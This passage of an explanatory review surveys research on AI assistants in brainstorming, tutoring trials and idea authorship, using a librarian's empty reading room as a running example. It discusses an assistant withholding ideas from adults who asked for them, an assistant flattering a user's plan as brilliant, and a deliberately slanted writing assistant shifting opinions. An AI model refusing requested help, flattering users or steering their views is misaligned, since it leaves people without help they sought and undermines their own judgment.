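| No-AI group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this result doesn't prove that answers do harm and hints don't. Liu and colleagues say that the comparison is not necessarily causal. The groups had done about equally well on three easy problems at the start, which is some reassurance, but so few easy problems can't reveal small differences in skill.

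The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant had no more help than the no-AI group, yet their solve rate on the final problems was 12 percentage points higher. Unless this was chance, they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. The same could be true of people who asked for hints instead of answers.

### Creativity after seeing ideas or strategies

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) studied a task much closer to brainstorming. They had 460 people do the alternative uses test for three objects, spending two minutes on each. One group worked alone, another saw seven uses from GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding uses, based on a standard brainstorming technique. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and did the test again with a new object and no AI.

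People who had seen ideas did about as well in the final round as people who had worked alone, with no significant difference in the originality, number or variety of their ideas. People who had seen strategies produced as many ideas as the others, but their ideas were less original than those of people who had worked alone. Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's list and across the group.

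One reason the ideas did no detectable harm may be that people hardly used them. GPT-4o's suggestions scored nearly half a point higher for originality, on a five-point scale, than what people submitted while they could see them. If people mostly kept thinking for themselves, they offloaded little, so offloading could have done them little harm.

In a second experiment, 640 people had to find a word that links three others. For "shelf", "log" and "worm", the answer is "book". On three of these puzzles, some people saw GPT-4o's answer, some saw its list of associations for each word and were encouraged to find the connection themselves, and some had no help. On two later puzzles without AI, people who had seen the associations were about 11 percentage points less accurate than those who had never had help. People who had seen answers were not detectably less accurate than those who had never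 had help.

This is almost the opposite of what Liu and colleagues saw among people who took answers and hints. Kumar's comparison has the advantage of random assignment. But the guidance was much longer than the answers, so the people who read it may have been more tired by the end. They also couldn't reply to it or ask for less.

None of the guidance was a question about what the person had noticed or thought, so the result isn't evidence against asking the librarian "What have you noticed on those mornings?" It is evidence against recommending ways to find ideas in place of the ideas themselves. "Try combining the room with another service, or turn the problem round" leaves the idea to the librarian, but it may lead every librarian to use the same few approaches. Kumar's participants were still using those approaches after the strategies were withdrawn.

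### Less thinking while the assistant is there

If supplying ideas weakens people's later ability, the most likely reason is that they spend less time coming up with ideas themselves. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), twenty student programmers each did two tasks with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and two with no outside help. With Copilot, they spent less time generating ideas and had fewer "aha" moments, but 32 of their 40 solutions were correct, compared with 18 of 40 without it.

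Copilot also made solutions more alike when people had to find an algorithm that met limits on time or memory, but it had no clear effect on variety when they designed an application, such as a calendar. The librarian's problem is more like the design tasks because it has many acceptable answers.

The number of insights people had seemed to depend on how they divided the work with Copilot. Eight people who came up with their own approach and had Copilot write the code reported 49 "aha" moments in total. Another eight, who handed the ideas to Copilot or relied on it at every stage, reported 11. Saghi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, because people had chosen their own way of working. The measure is also delicate, since participants had to think aloud and a pop-up asked them every five minutes whether they had had an insight. Nobody tested these programmers without Copilot afterwards,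 so the study can't show that they lost any ability.

Some participants had wanted to offload less than they did. They asked Copilot to help them brainstorm but got a finished solution, which they found easier to accept than to reshape into what they had in mind. One participant dropped a creative idea of their own because it looked like too much effort to carry out.

Offloading evaluation is harder to observe, because someone who accepts an idea unchanged may have thought about it carefully first. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore relies on self-reports from 319 people who used AI at work every week. They gave 936 examples of their AI use and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. They were less likely to say so when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they had more confidence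 in their own.

Much of the survey participants' critical thinking consisted of checking and adapting what the AI produced. A teacher who had generated a picture for a lesson on hand washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers and asked for a new one. The librarian would be doing the same by noticing that a proposed coffee hour clashes with the toddlers' singing group. People's own accounts from a single survey can't show that trust in AI caused anyone to think less, or that anyone's judgment got worse. Trusting a reliable tool with a routine email may be sensible.

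*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely reported study in this area and one of the least conclusive. In three sessions, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the scalp were less closely related. They also reported the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and some of their connectivity was still low.

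Only 18 people took part in that fourth session, including those who switched in the other direction. In a comment on the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study with this design needs about 159 participants. They also point out that weaker connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or attention rather than less thinking, and that two passages in the paper report opposite quoting results for the fourth session. The search-engine group could quote their essays about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit a simple rule that more outside help does more harm.

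Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that the study can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think in the long term. The team adds on its project page that it didn't separate idea generation from the rest of the writing, which is the most serious gap for someone deciding how an assistant should brainstorm.

### The argument for restraint

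These studies suggest an argument that an assistant should usually keep its ideas back when someone is brainstorming:

1. When an assistant supplies ideas, people come up with fewer of their own.
2. Coming up with fewer ideas now makes people worse at it later, when they have no help.
3. The loss lasts, or builds up with repeated use.
4. The loss matters to people even if they nearly always have an assistant.
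5. Holding back or asking questions would prevent the loss at an acceptable cost.

There is good evidence from Saghi's programmers and Huang's teams with early access to a model that people produce fewer ideas of their own. Kumar's participants are a partial exception, since they largely ignored the ideas they were offered.

There is less evidence that restraint prevents a loss in what people can do alone. In Wong and Qiu's study, students did better alone after thinking first, but guidance may have helped them too. Bastani and colleagues found that a tutor designed to support learning reduced the harm from AI help in high-school mathematics, but did not remove it. But in Kumar's study, guidance left people worse off than no help, so an assistant has to avoid doing the person's thinking in other forms as well as avoid giving answers.

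That leaves three doubts: whether there is a loss at all for ideas, whether it lasts, and whether it matters.

### Do fractions tell us about ideas?

People get better at dividing fractions by practising the procedure. Finding uses for a shoe doesn't depend in the same way on having found uses for a tyre. So it isn't surprising that copying answers left people worse at fractions, while being given ideas did no detectable harm to people's later originality.

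Persistence is more likely to carry over, because both fractions and brainstorming require people to keep working on a question after the easy answers run out. If AI ideas made people give up sooner, Kumar's participants should have listed fewer uses in the final round, and they didn't. But few people would give up within two minutes, and the librarian may need to keep thinking about the empty room for weeks.

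Thinking out loud also involves more than producing options. To work out why the room is empty, the librarian has to notice a pattern, think of an explanation and check it against what they have seen. This is closer to Liu's reading questions, which required people to work out how one argument bears on another, than to listing uses for a shoe. The case for the assistant holding back is therefore stronger when the librarian is trying to understand the problem than when they want ten possible events. This is an inference from the type of task, since nobody seems to have tested how well people diagnose their own problems after an assistant has diagnosed several for them.

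### Do the effects last?

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes with AI, and say they don't know whether the effects would last for hours or days. That probably depends on the cause. If working alone merely feels slow after instant answers, the feeling could wear off within hours. If the cause is missed practice, one session doesn't matter much because a person can catch up. But someone who asks for the answer every day never catches up, so a small effect could grow large over time.

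In the longest experiment on ideas, *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), 61 college students did creative tasks over seven days, with or without ChatGPT. Those who had it were more creative for five days. They returned to their baseline when they lost it on the seventh day, and were still there at a follow-up on the thirtieth. This means that they gained nothing lasting, but it doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that ChatGPT limits people's creative ability in the long run, because they didn't fall below where they started.

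The students' ideas remained more alike after they stopped using ChatGPT. The study had so few students that it needs to be replicated, but the result matches what Kumar found after showing people strategies. The lasting effect may be a narrower range of ideas more than lower quality.

Short experiments could also understate the problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that people at work use these models for months, in conversations where the model responds to them, rather than for three rounds with a fixed list.

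### If the assistant is always at hand

A user could accept all of this and still not care how well they do without AI. Nobody asks accountants to prove that they can work without a spreadsheet, and most people now carry an assistant on their phone. On this view, a test without AI measures performance in a situation that rarely occurs. This objection is strong, and it gets stronger as assistants become more capable and easier to reach.

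People sometimes have to think without the assistant because using it would be awkward or too slow. If a colleague at the staff meeting says that the real problem is the heating, the librarian has to think about it on the spot. The usual reply is that the assistant might not be available, which is true but less persuasive, because a person can usually wait for a connection to return.

A more serious reply is that people need some of the same skills to use the assistant well. Lee and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's point that if machines do the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, people lose the practice that would prepare them for the exceptions. A librarian who has never worked out why a room is empty may not notice that the assistant's explanation would fit any library. The librarian also has to decide what to tell the assistant, and a person who has stopped looking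 for explanations may stop noticing the details needed to find one.

Liu and colleagues add that some skills are steps towards others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator. This argument applies well to schoolchildren and a trainee librarian, but less well to someone who has run a library branch for twenty years.

The objection holds for some kinds of work. If the librarian asks for ten names for the coffee hour, they miss some practice at naming events, but they have no particular reason to want it. The same goes for most information storage and calculation. The objection is weakest for evaluation, because someone who can't judge the assistant's ideas can't tell when to rely on the assistant.

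If assistants came to judge plans for a reading room more accurately than librarians do, librarians would have less need to catch the assistants' mistakes. But a librarian would still know better than the assistant what they want the room to be for, and would still be the one explaining the plan to the staff.

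## What tutoring research says about how much help to give

Teachers have long argued about when to explain and when to let a student struggle. They have also tested the question more thoroughly than anyone has for brainstorming, often by taking the help away and seeing what students can do alone. Most of this research is in mathematics and science, where the tutor knows the answer.

### The assistance dilemma

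A tutor can give a student information, or withhold it so that the student has to produce it. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this choice the assistance dilemma. Giving information is fast and accurate, but the student may copy it without thinking. Withholding it makes the student practise, but they may get nowhere or practise a mistake. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* links the problem to a long dispute between supporters of direct instruction and discovery learning. It argues that neither side is right in general, because the best amount of help depends on the goal and what the student already knows.

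Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, work with a way of putting numbers on the trade-off. If p is the chance that a student succeeds at a practice problem, then:

learning per minute = (p × benefit of success + (1 − p) × benefit of failure) / (p × time for success + (1 − p) × time for failure)

With more help, a student is more likely to succeed but learns less from each success. In a hypothetical example, a success takes two minutes, and a failure takes four minutes and gives the student one point of learning. The table shows a beginner's results with three amounts of help.

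| Help | Chance of success | Points learned from a success | Points learned per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 4 | 0.5 |
| A hint | 75% | 3 | 1.0 |
| The full solution | 100% | 1 | 0.5 |

The hint is best for this beginner. A more experienced student who succeeds 90% of the time without help learns about 1.7 points per minute that way. A hint would guarantee success but reduce learning to 1.5 points per minute.

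### Scaffolding, fading and expertise

David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the idea of scaffolding in 1976, after watching a tutor help 30 children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. The tutor handled the parts that a child couldn't yet manage, so the child could work on the rest. Scaffolding is this kind of temporary help, and fading means gradually withdrawing it as the learner improves.

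Their paper described tutoring but did not compare methods. Hendrick, in *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, argues that educators later merged it with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of what children can do with help, and treated the combination as better supported than it was. A related study by Wood and Middleton offers more direct evidence. VanLehn (2007) reports that children in the study learned most about assembling a puzzle from tutors who gave just enough information for the next move. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole assembly and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

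Help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more advanced, a pattern known as the expertise reversal effect. In 2001, Slava Kalyuga and colleagues found that trade apprentices who were new to a topic learned more from studying worked examples than from solving problems. After more training, they learned more from solving problems. The usual explanation is that a worked example saves beginners from searching for a solution they aren't equipped to find, while experienced learners have to use attention to match the example to what they already know.

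Despite this effect, experts can sometimes learn more than novices from a finished product. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see what was good about a draft.

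### Struggling first

Manu Kapur calls it productive failure when students attempt a problem they haven't learned to solve, usually fail, and then get an explanation. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies between lessons in this order and lessons that started with the explanation. Students who tried the problem first did moderately better, by about 0.36 standard deviations.

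The advantage of trying a problem before instruction depends on the learner and the goal. According to Tech & Learning's *Study*, it did not appear among second and fifth graders, and starting with instruction worked equally well for learning procedures. Sinha says, for example, that either order is fine for learning to calculate the standard deviation, but trying first helps students understand why the steps work and apply them to a new problem.

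These experiments support delaying an explanation but not leaving it out, because students in both groups received one. A librarian who struggles with the empty room for half an hour and then hears nothing useful has gone through the failure without the explanation the students got.

### How closely to follow each step

A tutor also has to decide how often to step in. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, summarized in the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, compared human tutors with two kinds of tutoring software. Answer-based programs, which respond only to a student's final answer, improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations compared with no tutoring. Step-based programs, which respond to each line of the student's work, improved it by 0.76. Human tutors, who can discuss anything at any level of detail, improved it by 0.79.

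When a student is confused by one step, a human tutor can draw out a chain of smaller inferences. According to LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, this surprisingly seems to add almost nothing to ordinary help with the step.

VanLehn and colleagues had found something similar in their 2007 physics experiments, where students received the same content through dialogue or text. Dialogue was clearly better only when beginners studied material meant for more advanced students. When the material suited the student, reading worked about as well. So a long series of questions is most likely to be worth the time when a person couldn't follow a plain explanation.

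### A plain chatbot and one limited to hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of an AI tutor. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). In four 90-minute sessions, students practised mathematics with their textbook and notes, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with GPT Tutor, a version that had teacher-written hints and instructions not to give away answers.

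During practice, the plain chatbot raised students' grades by 48% compared with the textbook group, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On a later exam taken without help, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. GPT Tutor's hints removed most of the harm, but practicing with it brought no detectable gain in what students could do alone.

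The two chatbots also differed in accuracy. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to every problem and a list of common mistakes, whereas plain GPT-4 got only about half of the problems right. Some students who copied its answers copied errors, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the difference in students' results came from the hints.

A plain chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. The essays they wrote unaided a week later were also 0.24 standard deviations better.

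Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking it to explain things. The 9% who had it do the work submitted better essays on the day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This comparison isn't causal, because students chose how to use the AI. The overall result is causal, and it probably differs from the Turkish one because the tasks were different. The Turkish students had already had a lesson and needed practice, but copying replaced that practice. The undergraduates needed information, and the chatbot provided it in a form they could question.

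### Tutors with prepared feedback

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class. Each of 194 physics students at Harvard learned one topic from the tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together before hearing an explanation. The students learned significantly more from the tutor, in less time. KQED reports that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he planned to use in class and instructed it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students could also work at their own speed with the tutor, but not in class.

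The UK trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong, one group saw a hint that teachers had written for that mistake, and the other group chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked LearnLM's messages and could rewrite them. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's answer and an explanation of the likely misunderstanding. The table shows the success rates from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

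| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Talking to a human tutor gave pupils a 26-point advantage on the question they had just discussed, but less than 5 points on the next topic. Fixing a mistake with help is much easier than learning something that carries over to the next topic. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on the next topic could be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1.4-point deficit to a 12.4-point lead.

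The supervisors approved about three quarters of LearnLM's messages with little or no change. Of the edits they made, 44% adjusted the pace to avoid exasperating pupils. The results therefore apply to a model that asks questions under the supervision of a teacher who can stop it.

### Socratic tutors in 2026

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested a Socratic tutor that worked without human supervision. The researchers expected it to be a waste of time. They had 400 adults write equations for problems about fences, such as one around a dog yard with a 10-foot gate. After each of three problems, people got one of four kinds of feedback: the correct answer; the answer and a standard explanation; the answer, a standard explanation and an explanation of their own mistake; or a conversation with the tutor.

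When one person left out a side of the yard, the tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and then how the gate would change it. If someone still didn't have a correct equation after six replies, the tutor stated it and explained why it was right. The table shows the average results from Asher and colleagues. The scores are for harder versions of the practice problems, and people rated frustration from 1 to 6.

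| Feedback | Score | Minutes of practice | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 6.8 | 3.13 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 | 3.23 |
| Standard and personal explanation | 42% | 7.3 | 3.05 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 | 2.53 |

The Socratic group scored 9 points higher than the average of the two explanation groups (d = 0.24), which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). It had no advantage on two other types of fence problem. Its members also practised for almost twice as long, and giving the other groups extra problems might have helped them as much.

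The lower frustration is harder to dismiss. In the car experiment, questions took more effort than other kinds of AI help, but here people found them less taxing than reading an explanation. Asher and colleagues think this is because the tutor helped people succeed after a mistake, which happened for 131 of 206 errors. People who corrected more of their errors were less frustrated, though more capable people may have both corrected more errors and felt less frustrated. The result may not apply to someone thinking out loud, who rarely gets the satisfaction of seeing an equation come out right.

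Students in schools have been much less willing to engage. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor that coaches students instead of answering. Khanmigo raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises do without AI. The typical student messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. According to Chalkbeat, many students went off topic or tried to get it to reveal the answer.

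Khanmigo waited for students to ask for help, whereas Asher's tutor stepped in after every error. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) also found that this kind of structure matters. Requiring students to get three problems in a row right did not by itself raise their scores on a later test. The most encouraging results came when that routine included AI help, though the gains were only marginally significant.

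### Which features helped

These tutors combined several features, and the trials mostly tested them as packages. Some comparisons between trials are still informative.

Hints protected the Turkish students from the effects of copying, but there is little evidence that hints alone teach more than ordinary practice. In Asher's experiment, tailoring an explanation to a person's mistake had no detectable benefit. Questions did better, but they came with a second attempt, smaller steps and an encouraging tone, so the questions alone may not explain the result. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) doesn't settle which kind of help works best, because its instructors built different kinds of assistants: Socratic coaches for 19 classes, study tutors for 18 and course guides for 25.

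Nearly all of the successful designs used prepared material. GPT Tutor, Kestin's tutor, LearnLM and Asher's tutor all had the answer or a teacher's notes before the student typed anything. Teachers may no longer need to write this material. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* (2026) also had answer keys, but they wrote the keys themselves, along with the lesson plans and problems, for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Students learned as much from them as from human tutors.

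The successful tutors also had students try before getting help, and most had some way to stop. Kestin's students set their own pace, Asher's tutor stopped withholding answers after six replies, and LearnLM's supervisors cut its questions short. An assistant could do both without knowing any answers.

### A Socratic tutor with no right answer

Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, came closest to testing a tutor on the kind of thinking the librarian is doing. They asked 65 secondary-school students in Switzerland to write an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, and then revise it with a chatbot. Half used MAIKE, which looks for weak points in an essay's argument, picks a question about one of them, and keeps track of what the student has said. The others used a chatbot with the same model and a single tutoring prompt. Neither chatbot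 was supposed to write any of the essay.

MAIKE's users devoted more of their messages to ideas than users of the simpler chatbot did (56% compared with 44%), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their essays improved no more often. Teachers gave higher overall scores to the final drafts of 12 of 30 students with MAIKE and 13 of 32 with the simpler chatbot. Students with MAIKE who more often discussed an idea and then revised the essay tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.49), but keener students may do more of both.

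The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Essays are also harder to judge consistently than fence equations. The researchers had to drop two of their five scoring criteria, one for evidence and one for how fairly an essay treated opposing views, because the two teachers agreed on them no more often than chance would predict. If experienced teachers can't agree on whether an argument has a weakness, a chatbot that asks about that weakness may be steering the student towards its own opinion.

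### What carries over to thinking out loud

The librarian differs from a student in three important ways. Nobody knows the right answer about the reading room, the librarian hasn't agreed to be taught, and they probably want visitors rather than practice at attracting them.

When there is no right answer, the assistant can't use errors to decide when to step in, as a tutor does. Asher's tutor could respond to every wrong equation, but "Maybe retired people?" is neither right nor wrong. The assistance formula has the same problem, since no one can say what counts as success on a musing. The effect sizes from tutoring therefore don't transfer, and neither does the technique of asking small questions that lead someone to a conclusion the tutor already holds. That technique leads the student to the truth in the fences problem, but it would lead the librarian planning the reading room to the assistant's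 guess, which the librarian might mistake for their own idea.

Agreement matters because a tutor's right to withhold an answer comes from the student, who has signed up to learn, or from the school. An adult who asks an assistant for ideas hasn't agreed to this. If the assistant withheld them anyway, the adult might react like the students in the Khanmigo trial. They seldom used Khanmigo, even during mathematics sessions at school, and some tried to talk it into giving the answer.

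Whether an assistant should fade its help depends on the third difference. A tutor gradually withdraws help because the student is meant to manage alone eventually. If the librarian never wanted to get better at planning events, an assistant that helped a little less each month would become less useful without giving them anything they wanted in return.

Other findings hold up better, including the benefit of trying first. Research on ideas, including Wong and Qiu's study, also supports trying first, but for a different reason. In a productive failure lesson, a student's attempt prepares them to understand the explanation, while the librarian's attempt brings out what they know about the room.

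Matching help to expertise also applies here, but the librarian is an expert on the room and a beginner at running events, so the right amount of help depends on the subject. Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that explaining how to publicize a coffee hour would not harm the librarian's learning, and might help it, if the librarian then used the explanation to work on the plan themselves. Stopping the questions in time matters even more than it does in a school, because the librarian doesn't have to keep answering.

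Some people who think out loud do want to learn. A trainee might say, "I want to get better at working out why a room is empty, so don't just tell me." The trainee has then agreed to be tutored and set a goal. Some companies offer learning modes that let users make a similar choice in advance. The assistant could then ask for the trainee's explanation first, give a hint if the trainee gets stuck, and help less with the next empty room. It still wouldn't have an answer key, so it should present its own explanation as one possibility for the trainee to check against the visitor counts.

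## Whose idea it is and who judges it

An assistant can affect who comes up with an idea and who judges it separately, and people don't always notice. A trainee who gets the first version of a plan from the assistant can still come to understand and defend it by checking the assistant's explanation against the visitor counts. Another librarian might think of a plan unaided, ask the assistant whether it is any good, and go ahead because the answer was yes, which leaves the decision to the assistant.

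### What makes an idea someone's own

People can contribute to an idea by producing, shaping or choosing it. The librarian produces an idea if they are the first to come up with its content. They shape it by changing how it would work, for example by moving a coffee hour to eleven o'clock because the first bus arrives at 10:40. Renaming it wouldn't count for much. They choose it by picking it over the alternatives for a reason.

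Authorship of an idea also requires understanding it well enough to explain it and take responsibility for it. At the staff meeting, the librarian should be able to say how the coffee hour would fill the room, what they are assuming about the people who might come, and what would show that it had failed. They should also be prepared to take the blame if nobody turns up. A manager who signs a report without reading it is a poor sort of author, because they take responsibility for something they can't explain.

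Medical journals have stricter requirements for authorship, as Draxler, Werner and colleagues explain in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023). An author must have contributed to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, drafted or revised the text, approved the final version and taken responsibility for it. An AI assistant can't meet the last condition, because nobody can hold it to account. Rules like these settle credit among colleagues, but for a plan that grew out of a conversation, it makes more sense to treat authorship as a matter of degree.

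Felt ownership is a person's own report, and it can differ from each part of authorship. People can feel that they own content they didn't produce. They can also produce, edit or choose a text without feeling that it is theirs, or understand a colleague's plan thoroughly and defend it at a meeting without feeling that they own it. Researchers could score authorship from a record of the conversation, but most have relied on people's ratings, so these differences affect how much we can learn from the ratings.

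### Signing a text that doesn't feel like yours

In July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, Draxler's team asked 30 people to publish four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. Participants wrote one postcard themselves. The other three used text from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Participants changed up to 30 words of one, chose another from a set of three, and were given the last. They then filled in an author's name for each postcard and rated whether the text should belong to them or to the AI.

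People felt much less ownership of the AI postcards, whether they edited, chose or simply received them, than of the one they had written themselves. Felt ownership did not detectably differ among the three AI postcards. Editing gave people a greater sense of control than choosing or receiving did, but choosing from three postcards gave them no more than receiving one. Even so, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author of each AI postcard, and most of the others put only their own name.

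The researchers called this the AI ghostwriter effect, but the design of the form explains part of it, since an empty box probably doesn't prompt people to think of software as an author. In a second experiment, 96 people received a postcard and picked its authors from a list that included the AI, and 74% named the AI. When they believed that a person called Sasha had written the text, 82% credited a human writer. In both experiments, nobody had taken the trip, so an author had little to be held responsible for.

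The findings are old and the first sample was small, but they are a reason to avoid two shortcuts. One is inferring from the name on a document who produced it or how the signatory feels about it. The other is assuming that a plan will feel like the librarian's own because they picked it from three the assistant offered.

### Half a sentence, twenty options and an obvious answer

Suppose the librarian types "Maybe retired people could" and the assistant adds "meet for a weekly coffee hour". If the librarian was about to type the same thing, the assistant has saved them a few seconds and the idea is still theirs. If they were about to type "help label the old photographs", they may notice the difference and still accept the coffee hour because it is already on the screen.

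Someone thinking out loud often doesn't know how their sentence will end. If the assistant finishes it, the idea is the assistant's, but the librarian can easily believe they would have said the same thing anyway, and nobody can check afterwards. Most of the writers in Bhat's study likewise felt in control of what the suggestions had led them to say. An assistant should therefore let people finish their own sentences when they are still working out what to say.

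Picking one of twenty options can be a large contribution or almost none. One librarian takes the third plan because it sounds nice. Another rules out twelve plans that need evening staff and five that clash with the toddlers' singing group, then uses the visitor counts to choose among the remaining three. The second librarian has contributed knowledge the assistant didn't have and can explain why she rejected the other nineteen plans. Draxler's participants had hardly any basis for choosing among postcards about a trip they hadn't taken, so someone who chooses this carefully may not feel the same low ownership they did.

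A question can create the opposite mismatch. Suppose the assistant asks, "Is there anywhere nearby where retired people can get a hot drink in the morning?" and the librarian replies, "No, but we could serve coffee!" The librarian said it first and may feel the pleasure of discovery. But the assistant had already picked the people, the time of day and the drinks, so the librarian probably feels that more of the idea is theirs than really is. The high ownership ratings that Maier and colleagues found when a model asked questions could also overstate people's contributions, since those questions came with facts and analogies. The librarian can still make the idea more their own by working out who would run the coffee hour and what would bring people back a second time.

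### Forgetting where an idea came from

These distinctions are harder to keep track of a week later. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people for short ideas on eight problems, such as plastic in the ocean. People came up with their own ideas for half of the problems and took ideas from a chatbot for the other half. They then added a sentence about each idea, writing half of these sentences themselves and getting the chatbot's help with the rest.

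About a week later, participants saw the sentences again, mixed with unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered, they said whether the idea, and then the sentence itself, was their own or had come with AI support. The table shows Zindulka and colleagues' estimates of how often participants were right.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
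|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% |

A librarian who accepts a suggestion and then develops it is in the same position as the people who wrote sentences about the chatbot's ideas. Those people usually credited themselves with the ideas, so they were right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and was no higher when they were right.

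Zindulka and colleagues suggest that working on an idea makes people feel they came up with it. The test may also have contributed to the mistakes, because it showed people the sentences but not the original ideas. They may have recognized their own writing and assumed the idea was theirs too, which would explain why mistakes were more common when the idea and the sentence came from different sources. The ideas were also easy to forget, since each person submitted 40, some as generic as "eco-friendly materials", for problems the researchers had chosen. A librarian would probably be better at remembering where a single plan they care about came from, though nobody has tested this.

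Someone can forget where an idea came from and still be an author of it. If the librarian has reworked the coffee hour and can defend it, they have shaped it, and only the credit is wrong. The mistake does more harm when it changes how much people trust the idea. A librarian who believes the plan came from months of watching the room will think it better informed than it is, and so will colleagues who respect the librarian's experience. People also often make the opposite mistake. When the chatbot had written the sentence, people credited the chatbot with about a third of their own ideas.

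The researchers recommend doing a whole piece of work either alone or with AI, because people remembered sources better when they hadn't mixed the two. This is poor advice for someone thinking out loud, who may benefit from developing the assistant's suggestion or getting help with a thought of their own. It is more practical to keep a record of whose idea was whose. At the end of a conversation, the assistant could write, "You noticed the bus times and thought of retired people. The coffee hour was my suggestion."

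### What judgment involves

Judgment covers both assessing ideas and deciding what to do with them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes three ways an assistant can undermine a person's judgment. The person may come to believe something false, make a value judgment that doesn't reflect their own values, or act in a way that doesn't fit those values.

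Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could lead them to put economic needs above protecting the forest when that isn't really their priority. Or it could draft a public comment that they send without noticing that it misstates their position. The librarian could likewise come to believe that a bus arrives at nine when it doesn't, accept without considering it that a full room matters more than a quiet one, or send out a poster that promises something they never wanted to offer.

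A user can ask for an opinion and still use their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues don't count deference as harmful in itself, and they accept that people can lose a skill without losing control of their lives. The librarian can ask, "Which of these would you pick?" and still make the decision if they weigh the answer against what they know.

A user can develop an idea themselves without assessing whether it is good. Suppose the librarian comes up with a repair workshop, works out every detail and can explain how it would run. They ask the assistant whether it is a good idea, and when it says the idea is brilliant, they order the tools. A librarian who instead gets the idea of a coffee hour from the assistant, checks it against the visitor counts and the budget, and approves it unchanged has judged it well but contributed little else.

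Losing the ability to judge an idea is usually more serious than not having come up with it. People happily use plans, recipes and routes that someone else devised. But if they can't assess a plan, they can't tell whether to keep it, even if they devised it themselves.

### Opinions that arrive with the words

An assistant can sway a user's judgment before the user asks for its opinion. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey about their own views.

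The experiment was historically important because it showed that help with wording can change attitudes. But the researchers deliberately gave the model a slant and surveyed people right after they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show how large an ordinary assistant's effect would be or how long it would last. The more likely problem with an ordinary assistant is that it pushes people further in the direction they already lean.

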